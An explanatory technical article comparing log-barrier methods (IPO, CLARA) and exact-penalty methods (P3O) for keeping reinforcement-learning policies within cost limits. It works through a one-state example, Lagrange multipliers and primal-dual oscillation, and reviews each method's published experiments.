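# Log barriers and exact penalties for keeping a reinforcement-learning policy within safety limits

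## The problem both methods try to solve

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, called a cost, and limits how much cost the agent may incur on average. The cost might count a robot's collisions or falls, or a language model's harmful answers.

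Algorithms that train neural networks generally follow the gradient of one objective, so a single formula has to include both the reward and the limit. A logarithmic barrier adds a term that falls towards minus infinity as the agent's cost approaches the limit from below. An exact penalty subtracts an amount proportional to any cost above the limit, and nothing otherwise. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) introduced the standard barrier algorithm, Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO). *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard penalty algorithm, P3O.

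### Rewards, costs and the limit

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. In deep reinforcement learning the rule is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. Running the policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The expected discounted reward is the average total over many runs, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

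J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Every step also produces a cost, and the expected cost has the same form:

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximising J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where d is a cost limit set by the designer. The policies that satisfy this inequality form the feasible set. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet all of them. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem in this general form. The margin of a policy is d − C(π), which is positive below the limit, zero at it and negative above it. Sign conventions differ between papers. Liu and colleagues use cost minus limit, the negative of the margin, while *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) writes each requirement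 as a reward that must stay above a minimum.

A designer could avoid the limit by subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, which gives an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their first reason is that the designer cannot know in advance which multiple gives the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Their second is that a fixed multiple does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning. They concede that, even with a limit, a badly designed cost function leads to unsafe behaviour however closely the agent obeys it. But they reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions, and that a cost such as striking a person should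 carry over from one task to the next. They present the benefits of separating cost from reward as a conjecture.

The same formalism applies to language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a learned helpfulness score as the reward and a learned harm score as the cost. In its experiments, loosening the limit raised helpfulness and lowered harmlessness.

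### A one-state example

A very small problem shows most of the mechanics. It has one state, and the agent chooses once per run between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0.2. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of the risky action.

Expected reward and expected cost both equal p, so the margin is 0.2 − p and the feasible set runs from p = 0 to p = 0.2. The best feasible policy is the randomised policy p = 0.2, which has an expected reward of 0.2 and a margin of zero.

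### The Lagrange multiplier

The Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, λ*, is the rate at which the best achievable reward would rise if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. In the example, moving the limit from 0.2 to 0.21 lets p rise to 0.21 and adds 0.01 to the reward, so λ* = 1. Had the limit been 1.5, no policy could have reached it. The agent would always take the risky action, a looser limit would gain it nothing, and λ* would be 0. The general rule, complementary slackness, is

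λ* × (d − C(π*)) = 0

where π* is the best feasible policy. Either the optimal policy uses up its whole allowance, or the limit has no price.

The multiplier does its work inside the Lagrangian, a formula that combines reward and margin:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(d − C(π)), with λ ≥ 0

For any fixed λ, maximising this over policies is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward r − λc. The maximum is never below the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy has a margin of at least zero, so the extra term cannot lower its value. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best feasible reward, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. In the example, the Lagrangian is (1 − λ)p + 0.2λ. If λ is below 1, the maximum is at p = 1 and equals 1 − 0.8λ. If λ is above 1, the maximum is at p = 0 and equals 0.2λ. The lowest bound is at λ = 1, where it is 0.2, the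 same as the best feasible reward.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the bound equals the best reward for any CMDP with bounded rewards and at least one strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose cost is below the limit. The problem is not convex in the policy, so their proof uses how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies form a convex set, so for any two policies there is a third whose reward and cost are weighted averages of theirs. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. With neural-network policies, the bound and the best reward are only approximately equal, but the gap shrinks as the network becomes able to represent more policies.

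The result is about values and does not by itself give the right policy. In the example, every p gives a Lagrangian of 0.2 at λ = 1, so maximising with the correct multiplier does not determine that p should be 0.2. A slightly smaller multiplier gives p = 1, and a slightly larger one gives p = 0.

Strict feasibility also puts a ceiling on the multiplier. Suppose some policy π₀ has a positive margin ξ. The best feasible reward equals the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ*, which is at least J(π₀) + λ* × ξ, and so

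λ* ≤ (J(π*) − J(π₀)) / ξ

For the policy that always takes the safe action, this gives 0.2/0.2 = 1, which is the true value. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) also proves an upper bound on λ*, which limits the search for λ* to a finite interval. If even the most cautious policy can only just meet the limit, ξ is small and the upper bound is high.

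### How training changes the policy

IPO and P3O both build on policy-gradient methods, a standard way of improving a neural-network policy. These methods use the advantage A(s,a), which is how much more reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s than after acting there as the policy usually does. They average the product of A(s,a) and the gradient of log π(a|s) over sampled steps and move the network's parameters in that direction, which makes actions that did better than usual more likely. The cost advantage is defined the same way, with cost in place of reward. In the example, the risky action's reward and cost advantages are both 1 − p.

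Fresh data are expensive, so it is tempting to take many steps on one batch. But the batch came from the old policy, and it is a poor guide once the new policy has moved far away. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deal with this by changing the objective. Let ρ be the probability of a sampled action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The average of ρA is a surrogate objective, an estimate from old data of what the new policy would gain. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) maximises a clipped version of it:

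average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is ρ held between those two values, and ε is typically 0.2. Raising the probability of a good action, or cutting that of a bad one, by more than 20 per cent then adds nothing further to the objective. A change in the wrong direction still lowers the objective by the full amount. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint on the update, though a single task accounts for the negative figure.

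The same kind of surrogate estimates a new policy's expected cost. It takes the average of ρ times the cost advantage, divides it by 1 − γ, and adds the old policy's measured cost. P3O also clips this estimate, but takes a maximum where PPO takes a minimum, so that clipping errs towards overestimating the cost.

The surrogate uses data from the old policy, so it does not account for the different states a new policy visits. Achiam and colleagues show that a new policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint can still exceed the true limit by up to √(2δ) × γ/(1 − γ)² times the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. Here δ is the permitted size of the policy change, measured as a KL divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions). At γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900. This is a worst case, and typical errors may be far smaller.

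### Primal-dual training

The primal-dual method, a common baseline for both barriers and penalties, alternates between improving the policy on reward minus λ times cost and updating the multiplier by λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + α(C(πₖ) − d)), where πₖ is the policy after k updates and α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Because λ accumulates past violations, it lags behind the current one. In the example, suppose λ starts at 0 and p at 0.5. While λ is below 1, each policy update raises p, which is already too high. Once λ passes 1, p begins to fall, but λ keeps growing until p is back at the limit of 0.2. λ is then at its peak, so p keeps falling below the limit until λ has come down to 1 again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control,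 a feedback rule with a quarter-cycle delay. In their analysis, the curvature of the reward and the cost damps the oscillation. The example has no damping because both are straight lines in p, so with very small gradient steps p and λ circle the solution without settling. In their experiments, adding terms for the size of the current violation and for its trend damped the swings. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, still name the delayed multiplier as a cause of oscillation and prolonged violations in primal-dual methods.

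### A safe final policy and safe training

Stooke and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety. Safety of the final policy requires only that the last policy πₖ be feasible, meaning C(πₖ) ≤ d. Safe exploration requires C(πₘ) ≤ d for every policy πₘ that the algorithm runs, from m = 0 to k. A training run that spends a thousand updates at p = 1 and finishes at p = 0.2 meets the first requirement but violates the second for almost every m. Because m starts at 0, safe exploration also covers the agent's policy before it has learned anything. An untrained network that picks the two actions equally often has p = 0.5, so it exceeds the limit before the first update.

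Whether the constraints must hold during training or only for the final policy depends on where the training happens. A simulated robot can fall over ten thousand times without harming anyone, so the designer needs only a feasible final policy. On a physical robot, or with real users, violations during training can do real harm. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that primal-dual algorithms do not guarantee that the constraints hold during training. Their own method aims at a policy that is safe whenever training stops. With finite data this guarantee is probabilistic: given enough sampled episodes, an update turns a safe policy into another safe policy with at least a chosen probability. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of learning with zero violations, notes that the existence of a strictly feasible policy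 guarantees nothing during learning if the learner does not know which policy it is.

Benchmarks have often blurred the distinction between safe training and a safe final policy. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many compare algorithms only on the reward and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the average cost over the whole of training. This is an improvement, but keeping that average within the limit is a weaker requirement than safe exploration. An agent that alternates between p = 0 and p = 0.4 has an average cost of 0.2, exactly at the limit, even though half of its policies are infeasible.

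Even safe exploration, in this sense, limits only the average cost. At p = 0.2 the agent takes the risky action in one run out of five, and the policy is still feasible. Control barrier functions differ from the log barrier, despite the similar name, because they constrain the states a system may enter rather than its expected costs.

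## The case for a logarithmic barrier

The barrier is decades older than deep reinforcement learning. *Ragnar Frisch and interior-point methods* (Bjerkholt and Flåm, 2015) credits the Norwegian econometrician Ragnar Frisch as a pioneer of the approach. He set out a "logarithmic potential method" in memoranda at the University of Oslo in 1954 and 1955, and applied it to national economic planning. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed the full theory in a 1968 book. Their method solves a series of problems in which the logarithmic term has less and less weight, and they proved that the solutions converge to the solution of the constrained problem. *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?* (Shanno, 2012) compares the barrier to an invisible fence that shocks a dog more strongly as it nears the edge of the yard. The method is called "interior-point" because every trial solution lies strictly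 inside the limits.

Interest in barrier methods fell in the 1970s over worries about numerical errors when the barrier is very sharp. According to Boyd and Vandenberghe (2004), in the textbook chapter *Interior-point methods*, interest revived in the 1980s after researchers noticed how closely the barrier method resembled Karmarkar's new algorithm for linear programming. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) added a logarithmic barrier to PPO to restrict how far each update moves the policy. A year later, Liu and colleagues used one in IPO to limit costs instead.

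### IPO's objective and training loop

A hard limit can be written as an indicator function, which is 0 for a policy with C(π) ≤ d and minus infinity for any other. Adding it to the reward gives exactly the constrained problem, since no infeasible policy can be the best. But gradient methods cannot use this function because it is flat on one side of the limit and infinitely low on the other, so it has no slope to follow.

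IPO replaces the indicator with a smooth approximation:

(1/t) × log(d − C(π))

The logarithm is natural, and t is the barrier sharpness. The term is undefined when the margin is zero or negative. At t = 20, it lowers the objective by 0.12 when the margin is 0.1 and by 0.35 when the margin is 0.001. At t = 50, it lowers it by 0.05 and 0.14 at the same margins. A larger t therefore brings the term closer to the indicator function, with a flatter curve over most of the feasible set and a more sudden drop nearer the boundary.

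Liu and colleagues want a penalty that is zero whenever the policy is feasible. The logarithm only approximates this. It keeps rising as the margin widens and becomes a small bonus once the margin exceeds 1, so a policy already well under its limit still gains a little from reducing its cost further.

With m constraints, the full objective is

L_IPO = L_CLIP + (1/t) × [log(d₁ − C₁(π)) + … + log(dₘ − Cₘ(π))]

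where L_CLIP is PPO's clipped surrogate for the reward. In each iteration, IPO

- runs the current policy to collect a batch of trajectories, which record the observations, actions, rewards and costs;
- computes the advantages and the constraint values from that batch;
- moves the network's parameters along the gradient of L_IPO, using a standard first-order optimiser such as Adam.

The next iteration starts from the new policy. The sharpness t stays fixed throughout. Apart from the logarithms and the cost estimates they require, the algorithm is PPO.

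### The implied multiplier

The derivative of log x is 1/x. For a single constraint, the gradient of the barrier objective is therefore

∇J(π) − [1 / (t × (d − C(π)))] × ∇C(π)

The gradient of the Lagrangian is ∇J(π) − λ∇C(π), so the two match when

λ = 1 / (t × margin)

A gradient step on the barrier objective is a step on reward minus λ times cost, where the current margin determines λ. Halving the margin doubles λ. At t = 20, λ is 0.5 when the margin is 0.1, 5 when it is 0.01, and 50 when it is 0.001.

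The barrier's multiplier has no memory, so it does not lag as the primal-dual one does. In the one-state example, where p is the probability of the risky action and the limit is 0.2, the barrier objective is

p + (1/t) × log(0.2 − p)

Reward and cost balance when the multiplier is 1. With t = 20, the multiplier is 0.5 at p = 0.1, so training raises p, and 2.5 at p = 0.18, so training lowers it. With exact gradients and small steps, p settles at 0.15, where the margin is 0.05 and the multiplier is 1. Unlike the Lagrangian at λ = 1, the barrier has a single best policy, because its multiplier changes with p. But that policy's reward is 0.15, while the limit allows 0.2.

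If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier, set by its own margin. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on aligning generative models with several human preferences at once, also interprets the slope of a log barrier as a Lagrange multiplier. It adds that the multiplier of a non-binding constraint shrinks to zero as the barrier sharpens.

### The path of solutions as t grows

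In the example, the best p under the barrier is 0.2 − 1/t for any t above 5. It is 0.1 at t = 10, 0.15 at t = 20, 0.19 at t = 100 and 0.199 at t = 1,000. (At t = 5 or less, the best choice is p = 0.) Optimisation theory calls this curve of solutions the central path. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that each point on it satisfies the usual conditions for a constrained optimum, with one change. Complementary slackness requires the multiplier times the margin to be zero, whereas on the central path

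λ × (d − C(π)) = 1/t

As t grows, the product of the margin and the multiplier shrinks. If the limit binds, the margin goes to zero and the multiplier approaches λ*. Otherwise, the margin stays positive and the multiplier goes to zero. For convex problems with m constraints, the loss of reward is at most m/t.

Boyd and Vandenberghe also describe the path in terms of forces on a particle. The objective pulls the particle towards higher reward with a strength proportional to t, and each limit repels it, with a force inversely proportional to distance if the limit is flat. The particle rests where the forces balance. Raising t moves this resting point closer to the limit, but the particle never reaches it because the repulsion there is infinite.

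The classical algorithm follows the path in stages. It begins at a strictly feasible point, solves the problem for a modest t, multiplies t by a constant factor and solves again from the previous solution. Boyd and Vandenberghe say that factors of about 10 to 20 work well. They add that solving only once, with a large t, can work for small problems with good starting points and moderate accuracy, but is rarely, if ever, done.

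IPO's single fixed t is closer to that shortcut than to Fiacco and McCormick's method. But the textbook's conclusion does not directly apply, because it concerns convex problems solved with Newton's method, which uses second derivatives. Those problems are often solved to several decimal places, whereas policy-gradient training uses noisy first derivatives and does not need that much accuracy. A neural-network policy also makes the problem non-convex, so there may be several local solutions for each t and no single path.

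### Advantages claimed for the barrier

Supporters of the barrier stress that it has no multiplier to learn. A primal-dual method requires the user to choose an initial λ and a step size for updating it, while IPO requires only a choice of t. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, make the same argument for their own log-barrier algorithm, comparing it with an earlier method that needs a learning rate for the multiplier. Their algorithm also needs no projection step and no simulator that can start from any chosen state and action. Not needing such a simulator matters for physical machines, since an engineer cannot easily start a robot halfway through a fall.

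Extra constraints are also easy to include, because each one only adds another logarithm to the sum. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which needs second derivatives and computes a multiplier at every update. Liu and colleagues consider CPO difficult to use with several constraints. The barrier requires only a margin and its gradient, so the limit can apply to the average cost per step as well as to the discounted total.

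Another claim is that t is easy to tune, because both reward and cost rise with it. They do so by a revealed-preference argument. A larger t gives the logarithm less weight relative to the reward, so the best policy under it cannot have a wider margin or a lower reward than the best policy under a smaller t. This holds without convexity, provided that training finds the true maximum for each t. With several constraints, the sum of the logarithms still cannot rise, but an individual cost may fall.

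Liu and colleagues use this ordering to run a binary search for a t that gives a high reward and still satisfies the constraints. They usually start with t equal to the maximum discounted reward and report that a few trials are enough. They keep the same t for a task even when the cost limit changes. With exact optimisation, every t would satisfy the constraints, because the objective is undefined for an infeasible policy. The need to check feasibility therefore shows that IPO, which works from sampled data, can finish above the limit when t is too large.

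The main argument for the barrier in safe exploration is that it acts before a violation. Its multiplier grows as the policy approaches the limit, whereas a primal-dual multiplier and an exact penalty increase only once the cost is over the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that log barriers suit safe exploration because of this repulsion, provided that the steps are small enough. Larger steps can cross the limit before the barrier has much effect. In the example at t = 20, the gradient at p = 0.14 still points towards a higher p, and an update that moved p by 0.07 in that direction would skip the steep part of the barrier and exceed the limit.

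### IPO's experiments

In experiments published in 2019, Liu and colleagues compared IPO with two methods from 2017, CPO and Primal-Dual Optimization (PDO). They ran PDO with the same clipped surrogate as IPO to make the comparison fair. They also ran PPO and an older relative of it, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), neither of which accounts for cost. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

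The main comparison used three simulated control tasks with limits on the discounted total cost:

- In Point-Gather, an agent moves around a square containing two apples and eight bombs. It earns reward for apples, and the limit is 0.1 bombs per run.
- In Point-Circle, the agent earns reward for running anticlockwise around a circle but has to stay within a smaller safe region. The limit is 5.
- In HalfCheetah-Safe, a two-legged robot earns reward for running, subject to a speed limit of 1. The cost limit is 50.

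IPO reached a higher reward and a lower cost than CPO on all three tasks. CPO converged faster but stopped improving once it had satisfied the constraint. PDO matched IPO's final policy on Point-Gather, though its performance varied much more during training. PDO was the worst method on Point-Circle, and on HalfCheetah-Safe it stayed within the limit but had the lowest reward.

Liu and colleagues attribute PDO's poor result on Point-Circle to a bad initial multiplier and learning rate, both 0.01. In a separate test on Point-Gather, they raised the initial multiplier from 0.01 to 0.1 and lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, and PDO's performance changed noticeably. In the same test, raising IPO's t increased both reward and cost, as the theory predicts. These results support the claim that IPO is easier to tune, but they are weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned primal-dual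 method, since PDO eventually matched IPO on the one task where its settings suited it.

The experiments with limits on the average cost per step compared IPO only with PDO, because CPO does not support such limits. The limits were 0.005 on Point-Gather, 0.2 on Point-Circle and 0.01 on Mars-Rover, a grid world in which a rover loses reward with every step and has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling into a hole. IPO satisfied the constraint on all three tasks, while PDO sometimes finished above the limit and varied more during training.

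To test two constraints at once, Liu and colleagues added mines to Point-Gather and set separate limits for bombs and mines. Every version had two apples.

| Bombs (limit) | Mines (limit) |
|---|---|
| 3 (0.04) | 5 (0.06) |
| 4 (0.05) | 4 (0.05) |
| 8 (0.1) | 8 (0.1) |

IPO met both limits in all three versions and still earned a high reward. These runs had no baseline, so they show that summing logarithms can work, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

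The last test added normally distributed noise with variances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 to the agent's actions, whose components range from −1 to 1. IPO still converged to a satisfactory policy at 0.5, but the paper doesn't claim that it did at 1.0. This noise affects the outcome of each action, and IPO could learn from data that included it. A poor estimate of the margin is a different problem because it makes the implied multiplier wrong.

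### Unused allowance

Liu and colleagues also loosened the Point-Gather limit from 0.1 bombs per run to 1. The untrained policy collected about 0.8 bombs per run, so it met the new limit but not the original one, under which the barrier was undefined at the start of training. IPO and CPO both earned almost as much reward as PPO and TRPO, which have no limit. But CPO finished at about 1 bomb per run, more than the untrained policy, while IPO finished at about 0.25.

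Neither policy is better by the definition of a CMDP, because both are feasible and their rewards are almost equal. They differ because the barrier always gives some value to a wider margin. At 0.25 bombs the margin is 0.75, so the implied multiplier is 1/(0.75t). This is small but positive, which is enough to favour the policy that hits fewer bombs when rewards are nearly equal. A true Lagrange multiplier would be zero here, since a looser limit would not increase the agent's reward.

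The barrier left three quarters of the allowance unused and lost almost no reward, because hitting bombs did not help the agent collect apples. Most designers would prefer that outcome, although the formal problem gives no credit for it, and a designer who wanted no more than 0.25 bombs per run could have set the limit there. In the one-state example, by contrast, every unit of cost earns a unit of reward, so the barrier's wider margin reduces the reward from 0.2 to 0.15 at t = 20. The loosened test therefore favours the barrier on tasks where cost is a by-product of careless behaviour, but it does not show that the barrier makes good use of a tight limit.

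### CLARA and a sharpness that grows

Two years later, three of the same researchers and a co-author revised the method in *CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021). They say that a fixed t is time-consuming to tune and does not adapt to different systems, a less favourable view than the 2019 paper's. They also report that a large t can cause large fluctuations near the limit. Their algorithm starts with a small t, for stable updates, and multiplies it by a constant factor each time the policy converges. This brings back the series of problems that Fiacco and McCormick used. An initial phase lowers the costs one at a time until the policy is feasible, before training turns to the reward.

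*CLARA* also gives a guarantee that IPO lacked. It adds the barrier to the TRPO objective, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the old and new policies from the surrogate reward. The multiple is large enough that the result never overstates the new policy's true reward. Suppose the old policy is feasible and the update finds the exact maximum. The new policy then scores at least as well as the old one on reward plus barrier, and for one constraint this means

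J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ −(1/t) × log(new margin / old margin)

So the reward can fall only if the margin widens, and then only by a limited amount. At t = 20, an update that doubles the margin can reduce the reward by at most 0.035. The published bound replaces the new margin, which is unknown until the new policy is run, with an estimate from the old policy's data and the KL divergence. But the guarantee does not cover the algorithm that Liu and colleagues tested, because they found TRPO too complex to compute in large problems and used PPO's clipped objective instead.

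The application was a simulated mobile-phone base station that divides 100 megabits per second of bandwidth among video, voice and low-latency data users. The reward was total throughput. The cost for each group was the share of its demand that went unmet, summed over 500 one-second slots. With a limit on one group at a time, CLARA stayed within the limit and earned slightly less reward than unconstrained PPO, which far exceeded it. The original IPO, with its fixed t, also exceeded the limit. With limits on video and voice together, CLARA met both and matched the best reward of any method.

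IPO's failure here is evidence against relying on a single fixed t, and the researchers who reported it had no reason to understate their own earlier method. The comparison does not show how much of CLARA's improvement came from raising t, because CLARA also has the initial phase and an extra network layer that corrects individual actions, and either could have affected the costs.

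## The case for an exact penalty

A log barrier changes the objective for every policy, including those well under the limit, and its best policy always keeps some margin. A penalty method instead subtracts from J(π) a penalty that depends on the violation v = max(0, C(π) − d) and is zero when v is zero, so the objective changes only for policies over the limit. The new objective is defined for every policy, feasible or not. Whether its best policy is also the best feasible policy depends on how quickly the penalty grows as v rises from zero.

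### Squared penalties and penalties with a kink

The smoothest simple charge is c × v², for some positive coefficient c. In the one-state example, where p is the probability of the risky action and the limit is 0.2, the objective above the limit is then

p − c(p − 0.2)²

For any c above 0.625, the objective with the quadratic penalty has its maximum at p = 0.2 + 1/(2c). This is 0.25 at c = 10, 0.21 at c = 50 and 0.201 at c = 500, so every finite c leaves the policy at least slightly over the limit. The barrier's maximum is at p = 0.2 − 1/t, so it leaves the policy under the limit.

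The squared penalty cv² fails because its slope, 2cv, is zero at the safety limit, where the violation v is zero. Raising p increases reward at a rate of λ* = 1, so a small violation adds more reward than penalty. The policy settles where 2cv = λ*, which leaves a violation of λ*/(2c) for any finite c.

An exact penalty charges κv instead, so the objective is

p − κ × max(0, p − 0.2)

The objective has slope 1 below the limit and 1 − κ above it. With κ = 2, it rises until p = 0.2 and falls afterwards, so the best policy is exactly p = 0.2. The best policy is the same with κ = 20. If κ is below 1, the penalty is smaller than the gain from exceeding the limit, so the best policy is p = 1. At κ = 1, every p from 0.2 to 1 gives the same score. So κ has to exceed λ*, but increasing it further does not change the solution.

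A fixed Lagrange multiplier above λ* drives p to 0, because the Lagrangian keeps improving as cost falls, even after the policy has met the limit. With the exact penalty, p stops at the limit because the penalty has a kink there. Its slope jumps from 0 to κ, which can balance any λ* between those two values.

Zangwill (1967), in *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*, gave an algorithm that penalizes solutions that break a constraint. It generally solves a sequence of unconstrained problems, but concave problems need only one, or at most a finite number. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, credits exact penalties to Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. He describes them as an extension of the "big-M" method in linear programming, which attaches a very large penalty M to breaking a constraint.

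Later work established when a finite κ exists for problems that are not concave. Pietrzykowski (1969) required the gradients of the binding constraints to be linearly independent, so that no weighted combination of them cancels out. Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, weakened this condition. For limits such as those in a CMDP, they required only a direction of change that relaxes all the binding constraints at once.

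Han and Mangasarian also describe a class of exact penalties, in which the penalty can be any function of the violation v that is zero at zero, positive elsewhere, and has a positive, finite slope at zero. Both v and v + v² qualify, but v² does not. If the penalty is κ times the sum of the violations, κ must exceed the largest multiplier. If it is κ times the worst violation, κ must exceed the sum of the multipliers.

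The disadvantage of an exact penalty is that the objective has no derivative at the safety limit, where the best policy often lies. According to Burke, the use of exact penalties in algorithms has long been controversial mainly because this kink can prevent fast convergence near the solution.

### P3O's objective

P3O applies an exact penalty to each policy update. Let πₖ be the current policy, ρ the probability ratio from PPO, A the reward advantage and A_C the cost advantage. Zhang and colleagues start from a constrained update, which maximises the average of ρA subject to

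average of ρA_C + (1 − γ)(C(πₖ) − d) ≤ 0

The left side is the surrogate estimate of the new policy's cost minus the limit, multiplied by 1 − γ.

CPO solves an approximation to the same problem, and if the approximate problem has no feasible solution it needs a separate recovery step to reduce the cost. P3O moves the constraint into the objective instead:

average of ρA − κ × max(0, average of ρA_C + (1 − γ)(C(πₖ) − d))

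With several limits, the objective has one such max term for each, all with the same κ.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the limit is 50 and the current policy's discounted cost is 40. At the start of the update, ρ is 1 for every action and the average cost advantage is zero, so the expression inside the max is 0.01 × (40 − 50) = −0.1. The penalty is therefore zero, and the first gradient steps are the same as in ordinary PPO. If later steps raise the predicted cost above 50, the penalty becomes positive before the agent has run the new policy. P3O can therefore respond to a violation before it happens, but only if the surrogate predicts it.

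If the current cost is 60, the expression starts at +0.1 and the penalty is active immediately. Each step then follows the reward gradient minus κ times the cost gradient until the predicted cost returns to the limit. P3O's implied multiplier is κ above the limit and 0 below it. Like the barrier's multiplier, it does not depend on past costs, so in the one-state example a policy that starts at p = 0.5 with κ = 2 moves towards the limit from the first update.

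The last change is to clip both surrogates. The reward part becomes PPO's clipped objective, and the cost part becomes

average of max(ρA_C, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_C) + (1 − γ)(C(πₖ) − d)

If an action has a cost advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, an update that halves the action's probability gives ρ = 0.5, but the formula uses 0.8. An update that raises the probability by half gives ρ = 1.5, which the formula uses unchanged. Clipping therefore limits how far the formula's value falls when a costly action becomes less likely, but not how far it rises when the action becomes more likely.

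The rest of the training loop is PPO's, with an extra value network to predict each cost. The only new setting is κ.

### Choosing the penalty factor

Choosing κ is somewhat difficult because the largest multiplier is unknown and the worst-case error of the surrogate objective grows with κ. Zhang and colleagues offer two solutions, one of which is to raise κ on a schedule. After each gradient step, the algorithm multiplies κ by a constant greater than 1, up to a cap κ_max. The update ends early if the KL divergence from the old policy leaves a chosen range (0 to 0.01 in the experiments). The schedule lets κ pass the unknown multiplier, and the cap stops the approximation error from growing indefinitely. But if the cap is below λ*, the penalty cannot be exact.

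The other solution is to fix κ and normalise the advantages. Normalising shifts and rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Advantages from a task with rewards in the thousands are then on a similar scale to those from a task with rewards below 1, so the same κ can suit both. Zhang and colleagues report that this approach works well across tasks, and their supplement lists κ = 20 for P3O.

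With normalisation, the effective penalty weight changes from batch to batch even if κ is fixed. Let σ_R and σ_C be the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages in a batch. If the algorithm divides the whole cost expression by σ_C, including the current violation, the penalty per unit of cost is κσ_R/σ_C in the original units. This weight has to exceed λ*. Setting κ to 20 leaves a wide margin if σ_R and σ_C are similar, but a much smaller one if σ_C is far larger than σ_R.

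### The charges against IPO

Zhang and colleagues call IPO the method most similar to their own and make three charges against it:

- IPO needs a feasible policy at the start of training. The initial policy may not be feasible, in which case IPO needs a recovery phase first.
- The barrier can cause numerical problems as its penalty term goes to infinity.
- The solution of the barrier problem may not be exactly the solution of the original problem.

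According to the P3O paper, squared penalties and log barriers match the original problem only if the penalty for an infeasible solution goes to infinity, which causes numerical trouble and makes the approximation error unbounded. The paper presents P3O as free of all three faults because it accepts any initial policy and needs only a finite penalty factor κ.

These arguments are theoretical. Neither the experiments nor the supplement includes IPO, and the supplement lists settings only for P3O, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and PPO.

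### P3O's experiments

PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a primal-dual multiplier. FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space) first works out the best constrained update without regard to what the neural network can represent, and then fits the network to it. Zhang and colleagues compared both, along with CPO, against P3O on two tasks with a single limit:

- AntCircle is a version of the Point-Circle task from IPO's experiments, with a four-legged robot and a circle of radius 10. Each step outside the safe region costs 1, and the limit is 50 over a run of 1,000 steps.
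- PointGather is also similar to IPO's task of that name, but has eight apples instead of two. Each bomb also takes 1 off the reward, and the limit is 0.5 bombs per run.

Each algorithm trained for ten million steps with five random seeds. The table gives average scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle reward | 253.92 ± 11.67 | 214.45 ± 26.32 | 189.82 ± 52.12 | 232.08 ± 19.87 |
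| AntCircle cost (limit 50) | 46.18 ± 7.49 | 57.66 ± 9.42 | 27.71 ± 7.33 | 34.50 ± 11.21 |
| PointGather reward | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 3.14 ± 0.79 |
| PointGather cost (limit 0.5) | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O has the highest reward on both tasks, while CPO has a lower reward and an average cost over the limit on both. The paper gives percentage gains as shares of P3O's own score, so P3O's reported 15 per cent gain over CPO on AntCircle is about 18 per cent of CPO's score.

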